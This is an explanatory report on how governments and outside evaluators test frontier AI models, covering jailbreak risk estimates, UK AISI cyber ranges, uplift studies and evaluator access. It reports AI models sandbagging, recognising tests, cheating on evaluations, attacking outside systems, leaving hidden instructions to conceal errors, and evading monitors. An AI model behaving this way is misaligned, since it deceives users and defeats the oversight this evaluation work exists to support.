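In 2025, Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than 10–20% of days. In February 2026, it knew of none in at least the previous six months. It had fixed all but the most recent of the privately found jailbreaks, though more slowly than it had hoped. The delay matters because Clymer and colleagues' argument depends on the developer acting within a month.

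From this evidence Anthropic concluded that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk in this category was "very low but not negligible". In the published chapter, it doesn't derive this estimate from a number of attackers, a ban rate or an expected number of deaths. Anthropic redacted some passages for public safety, so it may have calculated more than it published. Readers can see which evidence it considered, but not how much worse that evidence would have to be to raise the estimate from "very low" to "low".

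Anthropic has also cut back on a kind of usage data that the method needs. In 2025 it described checking conversations after the fact, partly to measure how often people discover jailbreaks, with classifiers that can be slower and more accurate than real-time ones. By February it had given this work less priority because the results weren't actionable enough. Without such checks, a lack of known jailbreaks is weaker evidence. Anthropic admits that when its searches of private forums find nothing, it may be only because the searchers didn't get into the right places.

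The August report revealed a larger problem. Anthropic's blocking classifiers had not covered 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. After disclosing the gap, Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for the category, though no higher than "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, so the added risk may have been small. But the February verdict had relied on a mistaken belief about where the safeguards were running, and red-teaming the public product could not have revealed the mistake. Clymer and colleagues' safety case includes the claim that safeguards will stay in place throughout deployment, supported by the developer's commitments and a judgement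 that outsiders are unlikely to remove them. Given the contractor gap, a developer making that claim should also have to provide logs of where the safeguards were running.

For misalignment, meaning roughly that a model acts on aims its developer would find objectionable, the August report does break the risk into factors. Anthropic multiplies the probability of a problem by the expected harm and by the share of that harm its precautions would fail to prevent. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objects that this formula is true by definition and sees no way to add up the expected harms in practice. The same objection would apply to the uplift model if every term were a guess, but it is weaker when testers measure one term and another comes from company records.

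Outsiders can check a risk judgment stated in words, but they have to examine the reasoning because there is no calculation to redo. METR (2026) had access to some non-public material when it reviewed a different chapter of the February report, on the risk from AI that automates research. It concluded that the chapter did not adequately support its finding of very low risk.

OpenAI's published figures for GPT-6 Astra mostly compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests with cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. If every retry had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need an average of about 12 tries to get an answer from Astra and 2.4 from Sol. Whether the extra tries would stop anyone depends on how many refusals an account can get before OpenAI blocks it, and only OpenAI has the records to determine that. OpenAI also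 tested Astra on a mixture of difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers, and found it safer than Sol. Combining the two kinds of request makes the comparison more realistic but doesn't produce an estimate of harm.

Some companies' safety policies don't require test results and usage data to be combined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy 4% for its risk-modelling method and 0% for having a way to use red-team findings in a risk model. The policy included praise for red-teamers' early insights but no step for using those insights to estimate risk. Governments and developers also lack a common scale for rating findings. Anthropic says there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and has proposed one for discussion.

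Hacking is the most promising field for a full risk calculation, because attacks are common enough to provide data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Mavroudis, Papadatos et al., 2025) presents nine models of cyber attacks. They divide each attack into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. Unlike Clymer and colleagues' model, they account for new attackers drawn in by AI, but their estimates remain very uncertain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) goes further by calibrating its cyber model with public data on real incidents, and its estimate of expected harm depends on how a developer deploys an AI system as well as on what the system can do. Developers could improve such estimates with their own records of banned hackers. Anthropic has such records,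 but its August report does not treat hacking as a core threat, an omission that thezvi calls odd.

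## How is the work divided when measuring what a model can do?

Estimates of the harm from AI-assisted hacking depend on how well a model can hack when nothing restrains it. To measure this, the developer usually gives government testers a checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved during development, preferably one that is helpful-only or has its safeguards switched off. The developer can also advise on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort needed to get the model's best performance. The testers usually write the tasks, find out how long human experts take to do them, run the model and score the results.

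Both the developer and the tester can make a model look weaker than it is. The developer might send an out-of-date checkpoint, and the tester might give the model poor tools or stop it too early. These choices explain many of the differences between published results.

### Joint tests by two governments

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models together and share access to them. According to UK AISI, they published two joint tests of unreleased models that year, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and one of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. Both tests depended on the developers, because only they could provide the models before release. The institutes didn't need the developer to provide Kimi K3 for their joint test in July 2026, because that model is open-weight. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models on hacking.

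Two government testers can get different answers about the same model. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, while UK AISI found that it performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Both may be right, because CAISI's estimate combined five fields and UK AISI's covered only hacking.

The 2024 results are a poor guide to current models. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the best models in early 2024 could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

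### UK AISI's hacking tests

UK AISI runs two kinds of hacking test. Its narrow tasks are self-contained problems, such as exploiting a flaw in a website. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which the model has to plan and carry out a long attack.

The institute summarises a model's results on the narrow tasks as a time horizon, the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% time horizon at 16 minutes, so the model should succeed four times in five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The institute timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

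In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. At the first rate the horizon grows less than threefold in a year, and at the second almost sixfold. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out, and METR's data on software tasks imply 4.2 months. The trend therefore doesn't depend on one surprising model, but it is based on few long tasks.

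The tasks then proved too easy for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Only six tasks in the suite should take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. UK AISI had limited both models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. When it removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time. Results like these show that a model can do at least this much, but not how much more it can do.

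The ranges are harder. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network. Nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alerts, so success doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

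Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best at the time. A later checkpoint finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes the computers that control industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first checkpoint had never finished Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial controls.

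### What ten attempts can show

If a model's true success rate is *p*, the rate observed over *n* attempts will typically differ from *p* by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error. A common 95% range includes every value of *p* for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of *p*.

If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the lowest true success rate compatible with that result is about 11%. At that rate, the standard error is √(0.11 × 0.89/10), or about 0.1, so the observed 30% is almost two standard errors above it. The highest compatible rate is about 60%, where the standard error is about 0.155 and 30% is almost two standard errors below. The model might therefore succeed only about one time in nine, or more often than it fails.

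The same method gives these ranges of values for the main results on UK AISI's cyber ranges, including Zero Energy, which the institute introduced in December 2026.

| Model | Cyber range | Attempts finished | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
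| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence that Anthropic's later checkpoint was better. There is more than a one-in-three chance that two equally good versions with nine successes between them would differ by at least three. The later checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes real improvement more likely.

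For some decisions, the exact success rate hardly matters. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts has about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once if the true rate is 11%, and is almost certain to succeed if it is 60%. Either rate should worry the owner of a badly defended network. The rate matters more when a failed attempt alerts the defenders, because the attacker may not get another attempt.

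These ranges also cover only the variation between runs on the same network. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes NIST's distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Running The Last Ones a thousand times would give a very precise success rate for that network. UK AISI would learn more about how a model does on company networks in general by building more test networks, but that is much more expensive than repeating a run.

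### Why results for the same model differ

Differences between versions caused much of the confusion about Mythos Preview. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes an early internal version from the stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected companies on 7 April. The early version was close to GPT-5.5, and some people who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were relying on tests of that version. UK AISI's first results also came from an earlier checkpoint than its later results, so even a government tester with privileged access may publish figures for a weaker version than the one in use.

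Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. The April version was about seven months ahead of the index's previous trend (90% range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Labelling each result with the model version would take little effort and would have prevented part of the argument.

Token budgets also vary. UK AISI allows 100 million tokens on its ranges, 40 times the limit on its narrow tasks, and found that performance was still improving at 100 million. Newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do, so a low limit can hide progress. UK AISI also uses a simple scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of its work. The low limit on narrow tasks and the simple scaffold make UK AISI's time horizons easier to compare over the years, but also make them understate what a well-funded attacker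 could get from the same model.

Scoring can produce even larger differences. UK AISI averages over single attempts, whereas some developers count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. If *p* is the chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a task 30% of the time would get very different scores under the rules Epoch lists:

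| Test | What counts | Score at a 30% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's tasks and ranges | Average single attempt | 30% |
| Anthropic's test on smart contracts | One success in 8 attempts | 94% |
| OpenAI's capture-the-flag tasks | One success in 12 attempts | 99% |
| OpenAI's cyber ranges | One success in 16 attempts | 99.7% |

Smart contracts are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, and capture-the-flag tasks are hacking puzzles with a hidden piece of text to find. Counting the best of several attempts is reasonable if the attacker can keep trying, as thieves often can. But the gap between a developer's 99% and a government's 30% doesn't show that the government tested the model badly.

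Mythos Preview, for example, exploited every smart contract in Anthropic's test but finished only 3 of 10 attempts at UK AISI's range in the first round. Anthropic used the more generous scoring rule and tested contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025, some of which may have been described in the model's training data. UK AISI's range also requires a 32-step attack, which gives a model many more chances to fail.

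A shared test removes some of these differences. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have reported results on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios from the private security firm Irregular. Irregular confirmed to Epoch that the results are comparable. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%, while Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none. Governments can help spread such practices. In July 2026 a network of ten institutes, including the British and American ones, completed its first best-practice guidance on evaluation, as announced in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

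Evidence from real use also makes it hard to separate a model's ability from the money spent running it. After Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to companies to secure their software, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch reasonably concludes that the model was a clear advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget is uncertain.

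### GPT-6 Astra

Three groups have published results on GPT-6 Astra's ability to hack. OpenAI reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, which uses known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra turned far more of them into working attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Government testers can use held-out data instead, and NIST launched a testbed for this in July, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

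OpenAI's experts also directed tests against a browser and an operating system that both had strong protections. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. It escaped the browser's sandbox (the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer) and ran commands on the machine.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is less favorable. The model scored 100% on both simulated network attacks and vulnerability research, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored 52% on evading detection, compared with Sol's 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

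The two findings are consistent if Irregular's "fully hardened" targets were tougher than OpenAI's, or if OpenAI's experts got more out of the model. The second possibility matters because a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" rating by developing working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention, and OpenAI doesn't say how much direction its experts gave. OpenAI and an outside tester could tell the two explanations apart by attacking the same targets and recording every human hint.

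UK AISI tested Astra on a different kind of target, a fictional company's simulated network called Zero Energy, which it spent five months building. Unlike UK AISI's earlier ranges, this one has no deliberately planted way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (UK AISI, 1 December 2026) explains that the designers worked through likely threats and reviewed the network's security. The goal was to obtain the encrypted form of the system administrator's password, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian summary of The Guardian's report.

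UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass the UK's hardest cybersecurity test. GPT-6.2 Astra passed in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never passed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. When two models both succeed every time, cost is a more useful comparison than success rate, because it limits how many companies an attacker could afford to target.

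An error in the set-up weakens the result. UK AISI gave the models more access to internal systems than it had intended, though no login credentials, so the test showed what they could do once inside a network but not whether they could get in from outside. If GPT-5.6 Sol started from the same position, the error can't explain why it failed and the two newer models succeeded. UK AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

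Zero Energy also lacked cloud services, real users and a security team watching for intruders. These omissions probably made the attack easier, though Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought the network was likely better protected than many real ones. UK AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled and calls the results a minimum.

OpenAI tested a wider range of GPT-6.2's abilities than UK AISI did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published two weeks before the British results, has sections on biological and chemical capabilities, hacking, and the ability to improve AI itself. UK AISI published a much deeper test of one ability. That is probably a good use of a small public team's time, since companies already run broad sets of benchmarks but may put off building a test network that takes five months when they are preparing for a launch.

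### Uplift studies

None of these tests involves a person working with the model. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI, in its draft guidance, considers automated benchmarks best for structured, stable tasks with answers a grader can verify, and less effective where a human takes part. Testers need uplift studies to measure how much a model helps someone.

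METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

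That figure compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. It also depends on how quickly people were still improving near the end. If the Opus 4.6 group had stopped making progress after five hours, the last three hours would make Fable 5 look faster than it was. Still, the design suits a field in which models change every few months, because METR could extend the comparison by giving the same task to new participants with the next model.

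Studies of dangerous tasks are harder to run, partly because success is rare. Suppose 10% of novices complete a task without AI and 20% complete it with AI. A study needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With ten people in each group, a result of 2 successes without AI and 6 with it could easily be luck, since a gap that large would appear about one time in six if the model made no difference. Researchers can learn more from a small group by grading partial progress, but then the result depends on experts' judgement of which steps matter.

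For uplift studies, the subject of NIST's draft guidance SP 2400-801, a government can recruit participants, design tasks and hire graders on its own. It needs the developer for other parts:

- A helpful-only version of the model.
- A promise to keep that version available and unchanged until the last participant finishes, which may take months for laboratory work.
- An exemption from account bans for participants whose questions look like those of a weapons maker.
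- Evidence from real misuse about who the offenders are and how they use the model, so that the study recruits suitable people and gives them suitable training.

The last item is easy to overlook. If the hackers Anthropic has banned stand out for how well they organise AI agents, a study whose participants only type questions into a chatbot will probably underestimate the uplift.

### When a model recognises the test

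A model may act differently when it recognises a test, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. It might hide an ability by doing badly on purpose (sandbagging), or behave better than it would with a customer.

An AI system can learn a lot about its testers from the test environment. In April 2026 UK AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sealed environment on its own research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Models can also discuss in their written reasoning how someone will grade or reward them, which OpenAI calls "verbalized metagaming". Developers can search for such passages, but a model could recognise a test without writing that down.

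Evaluation awareness makes a model's failures harder to interpret than its successes. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whether or not it knew the network was fake, but one that fails may have lacked the skill or held back. Testers can check by training the model briefly on similar tasks and seeing whether its score jumps, though for a closed model this normally requires the developer's help. Someone also has to check successes by reading the record of a run to see whether the model solved the task or found a way round it, because UK AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

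A model that recognises it is being tested can distort tests of how it chooses to behave more than tests of what it can do. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.5% and have about a 61% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 100 runs. If the model recognised none of the tests, that chance would be only 0.6%.

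OpenAI and UK AISI reached different findings about Astra's behaviour. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very difficult hacking tasks in which they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In UK AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (which reach a target through software it relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

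Evaluation awareness might explain the difference, if Astra recognised OpenAI's test more easily than UK AISI's. A simpler explanation is that the two tests gave the model opportunities to misbehave in different ways, and that OpenAI had trained it to resist one kind better than the other. OpenAI built its test after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, it added an explanation of how the test related to the model's training. It also added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and UK AISI's result illustrates why that warning was needed.

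More realistic material should help, and developers have most of it. Besides replaying customers' conversations, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's work. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in this simulation. After removing private details, a developer could give government testers similar material, including the files, tool responses and half-finished work that make a setting convincing. The testers could then add an opportunity to misbehave that the developer hadn't seen in advance.

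This would work best for misbehaviour that arises during ordinary work. It would help less with a test like Zero Energy, because an instruction to break into a company's network looks suspicious in any setting. Connecting such a test to the internet to make it more realistic is also dangerous. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that models in UK AISI's July tests had acted against outside systems, and the institute ran Zero Energy without internet access.

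## How much access do government testers need, and on what terms?

Testers depend on the developer for unrestricted versions of a model, realistic test material and often the means to check whether the model is deliberately underperforming. How much access they need depends on what they are testing. Anyone with an account can check whether a chatbot will answer a forbidden request, but a tester needs to see the training records to find out whether training taught the model to hide its mistakes.

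### What each kind of access can answer

| What the tester gets | A question it opens up |
|---|---|
| Public queries, like any customer | Will the product on sale answer a forbidden request? |
| Helpful-only versions, and safeguards the tester can switch off one by one | What could someone do with the model after getting past the safeguards? |
| Safeguard documents, classifier scores and monitors' reasoning | How close did a failed attack come, and why did it fail? |
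| Internal activations and gradients | Did the model recognise the test without writing so? |
| Weights (the numbers that training sets) | Does further training of the tester's own choosing bring out an ability the model had hidden? |
| Training data and records | Did training reward the misbehaviour, and did the model see the test questions? |
| Staff and internal systems | Does the company do what its documents describe? |

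The order is approximate. Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3, but testers can learn little from them about what Moonshot trained the model on and nothing about how the company works.

Training records show where a behaviour came from. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users. A tester who could only query the finished model might notice hidden errors, but would struggle to tell when the behaviour began or which rewards encouraged it.

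One way to decide how much access a test needs is to start from a claim the developer makes. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, a private evaluator that studies whether models deceive their developers, proposes building assessments around confirming or refuting such claims. For example, a developer might claim that its filters cover every service, which proved false in the case of Anthropic's contractor chats. To check that claim, a tester needs a list of the services and logs from each.

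### The argument against black-box testing

A black-box tester sends a model inputs and sees only its outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that such a tester can't examine the parts of a system separately and learns little about why a failure happened or how to repair it. The results can also mislead, because a model may pass every question the tester tries and fail on a similar one. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to also have white-box access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, and what they called outside-the-box access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

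Gradients show why white-box attacks are so much faster. Let *L(x)* measure how far a model is from giving a forbidden answer, where *x* is a list of *n* numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. An attacker wants to know how *L* changes when each number changes. Someone who can see only *L* has to nudge the numbers one at a time and calculate

(L(x + h eᵢ) − L(x)) / h

for each, where *h* is the size of the nudge and *eᵢ* means that only the *i*-th number moves. That takes *n* + 1 queries. Someone with the weights can calculate all *n* slopes, which together make up the gradient, for roughly the cost of three queries. If *n* is 1,000, the comparison is 1,001 queries against about three. Prompts consist of whole words, so an attacker can use the slopes only as a guide to which words to swap, but the saving is still large. A real black-box tester usually can't even see *L*, only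 a refusal.

Criminals attacking a closed model don't have access to its gradients, so an attack that testers find using gradients may overstate the present danger. But it shows what could happen if someone stole the weights, and accounting for it leaves some safety margin in case attackers invent better methods.

### What deeper access has turned up

In the 2025 collaborations, government testers could see classifier scores and monitors' reasoning, which is well beyond black-box access. Private evaluators have since had even deeper access to companies' internal systems. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring and securing its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Customers can't send requests to that system, so an outsider would have had little chance of finding the vulnerabilities.

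Documents and interviews can matter as much as access to a model. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text and a draft critique by an internal team that stress-tests the arguments in such reports. With that critique, a reviewer can check whether the published report dealt with the company's own doubts. Anthropic also answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. METR later criticised the automated-research chapter of the February 2026 report, then published an updated review alongside the original because it expected the public text to change.

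Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the Hugging Face attack as its main example. The problem arose well before OpenAI had a finished model, so a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught it. Apollo gives three more general reasons for testing earlier and deeper:

- Some of the worst failures may happen while a company is using an unreleased model internally.
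- Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover all uses.
- A model may recognise a test and behave differently.

Apollo had an interest in the conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator that works inside a developer with access to internal material. Developers had also let outsiders test models before the final checkpoint. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and it told the Future of Life Institute that assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. But Apollo's point about internal use still holds, because testing an early checkpoint in the tester's own sandbox doesn't show what hundreds of agents do on the company's network.

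None of these cases is a controlled comparison, because the evaluators with deep access also had different targets and amounts of time. Evaluators can find things without deep access too. The Nightingale Collective uncovered the posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki using only public edit history. A developer could measure the value of deep access fairly cheaply by giving two equally skilled teams the same target and number of hours but limiting one team to public queries.

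### Why developers hold back

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without filters indefinitely, and the developer can't take the copy back. Each outside organisation that holds sensitive material is another place to break into. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes no sensitive information leaked. METR (2026) says it escalates security alerts that stay unresolved for 12 hours, takes continuing advice from outside experts, and runs security tests and audits at least once a year. These precautions are sensible, but foreign intelligence services may be more persistent than whoever stole the key.

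Companies also worry about rivals. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report from October 2026, describes fears at Anthropic and OpenAI that evaluators working on site could take proprietary information to competitors. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would hinder government testers more than most other evaluators, because much of their value lies in comparing companies. Some trade secrets are also evidence about risk. For example, how a developer rewards a model in training may be commercially valuable and may also explain why the model cheats.

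Custom
 privacy also limits access. People who tell a chatbot about an illness or a business plan haven't agreed to let a government read it. Anthropic withholds customer data even from METR, its most trusted outside evaluator. That protects users, but it prevents anyone outside Anthropic from reading real conversations to check how much misuse its classifiers miss.

Deep access also takes up engineers' time, often just before a launch, when they have the least to spare. Setup can also go wrong, as it did when a configuration problem kept UK AISI from verifying GPT-5.5's final safeguards. Developers could avoid some of these problems by keeping a test environment running for government testers between launches, as they do for their own staff.

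### What governments can't use or share

Governments can't use everything a developer might offer. CAISI's annual allocation would pay for less than 20 days of OpenAI's search through its agents' old records. To store and run a frontier model, a government would need a large cluster of specialised chips and enough security to protect one of the most valuable files in the world. For most tests it makes more sense to leave the model with the developer.

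Classified tests are an exception, because sending secret questions to a developer's ordinary servers would expose them. The model therefore has to run on machines cleared for classified work, as Claude 3 Sonnet did for NNSA. Those machines may belong to a government or a cloud company, but either way the developer has to allow a copy of its model, or at least a connection to it, in a place its own staff may not be able to enter.

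The results are also hard to share. In a hypothetical case, an agency tells a company that its model gave useful help on 3 of 40 classified questions. Engineers without security clearances can't see the questions or the answers, so they can't reproduce the failures, train a classifier on them, or argue that the answers were harmless. The company can restrict the whole subject, which would make the model somewhat less useful to legitimate users, or guess at a fix and submit it for another test. Clearing a few engineers would help them understand the problem, but they still couldn't put what they learned into an ordinary product's code or training data.

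NNSA's unclassified list of warning signs for Anthropic's nuclear classifier was a good way round this, though it took experts' time to prepare.

### Testing without handing everything over

A tester can work at the developer's offices, on its computers, with an escort. This protects the weights and trade secrets fairly well, and the tester can ask questions and follow up on unexpected results. It does little to protect the tester's own material from the developer, so it suits private evaluators better than a government team with secret test questions.

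A developer can also offer white-box tests through a restricted interface, an idea Casper and colleagues supported. The tester submits a program that reads activations or calculates gradients, the developer's servers run it, and the tester receives the results without holding the weights. The developer has to limit the results it returns, because a badly designed interface could leak the model a little at a time.

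If both sides have secrets, they can use a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. A test would work roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the model and the tester encrypts the questions. They agree on the program that will run the test and on what it may output.
2. The chip proves to both sides, with a cryptographic signature, that it is running exactly that program. Each side then sends the enclave its key.
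3. The enclave decrypts the model and the questions, runs the test and scores the answers.
4. The enclave releases only the agreed result and erases the rest.

A score out of 600 has 601 possible values, so it can carry at most log₂ 601, or about 9.2, bits of information. A model with a trillion weights of 8 bits each contains 8 trillion bits, so a tester could not steal it through any realistic number of scores. The enclave could also calculate a fingerprint of the model it ran, which the tester could compare with the fingerprint of the released model. This would prevent the confusion over versions that affected the results for Mythos Preview.

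The method has serious limits. Specialists often need to read whole answers to judge whether they would help a weapons maker, and each answer that leaves the enclave may expose part of a secret question. An automatic grader inside the enclave avoids this exposure but may misjudge the answers. The fingerprint doesn't cover the filters around the model unless the enclave runs those too. Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. CAISI's work with OpenMined may lead to an enclave of this kind. For now, an enclave would suit a secret multiple-choice test much better than red-teaming, in which the tester chooses each attack after studying how the last one failed.

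### A three-week pilot at OpenAI

Private assessors have tried the escorted method. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to test how well the company monitors its own AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

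METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities that could have let agents escape monitoring or security restrictions. OpenAI said it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. An agreement that ends after three weeks may leave testers no time to do so.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. That last condition is hard to justify, because readers need at least to know that something is missing, even when a company has good reasons to hide the details of a flaw in its monitoring. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

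### METR at Anthropic

By the time the summary appeared, both companies had promised more. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". But in negotiations, according to The Indian Express, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, though Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

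On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It wants evaluators to see that material and publish their evidence and conclusions instead.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR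 researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

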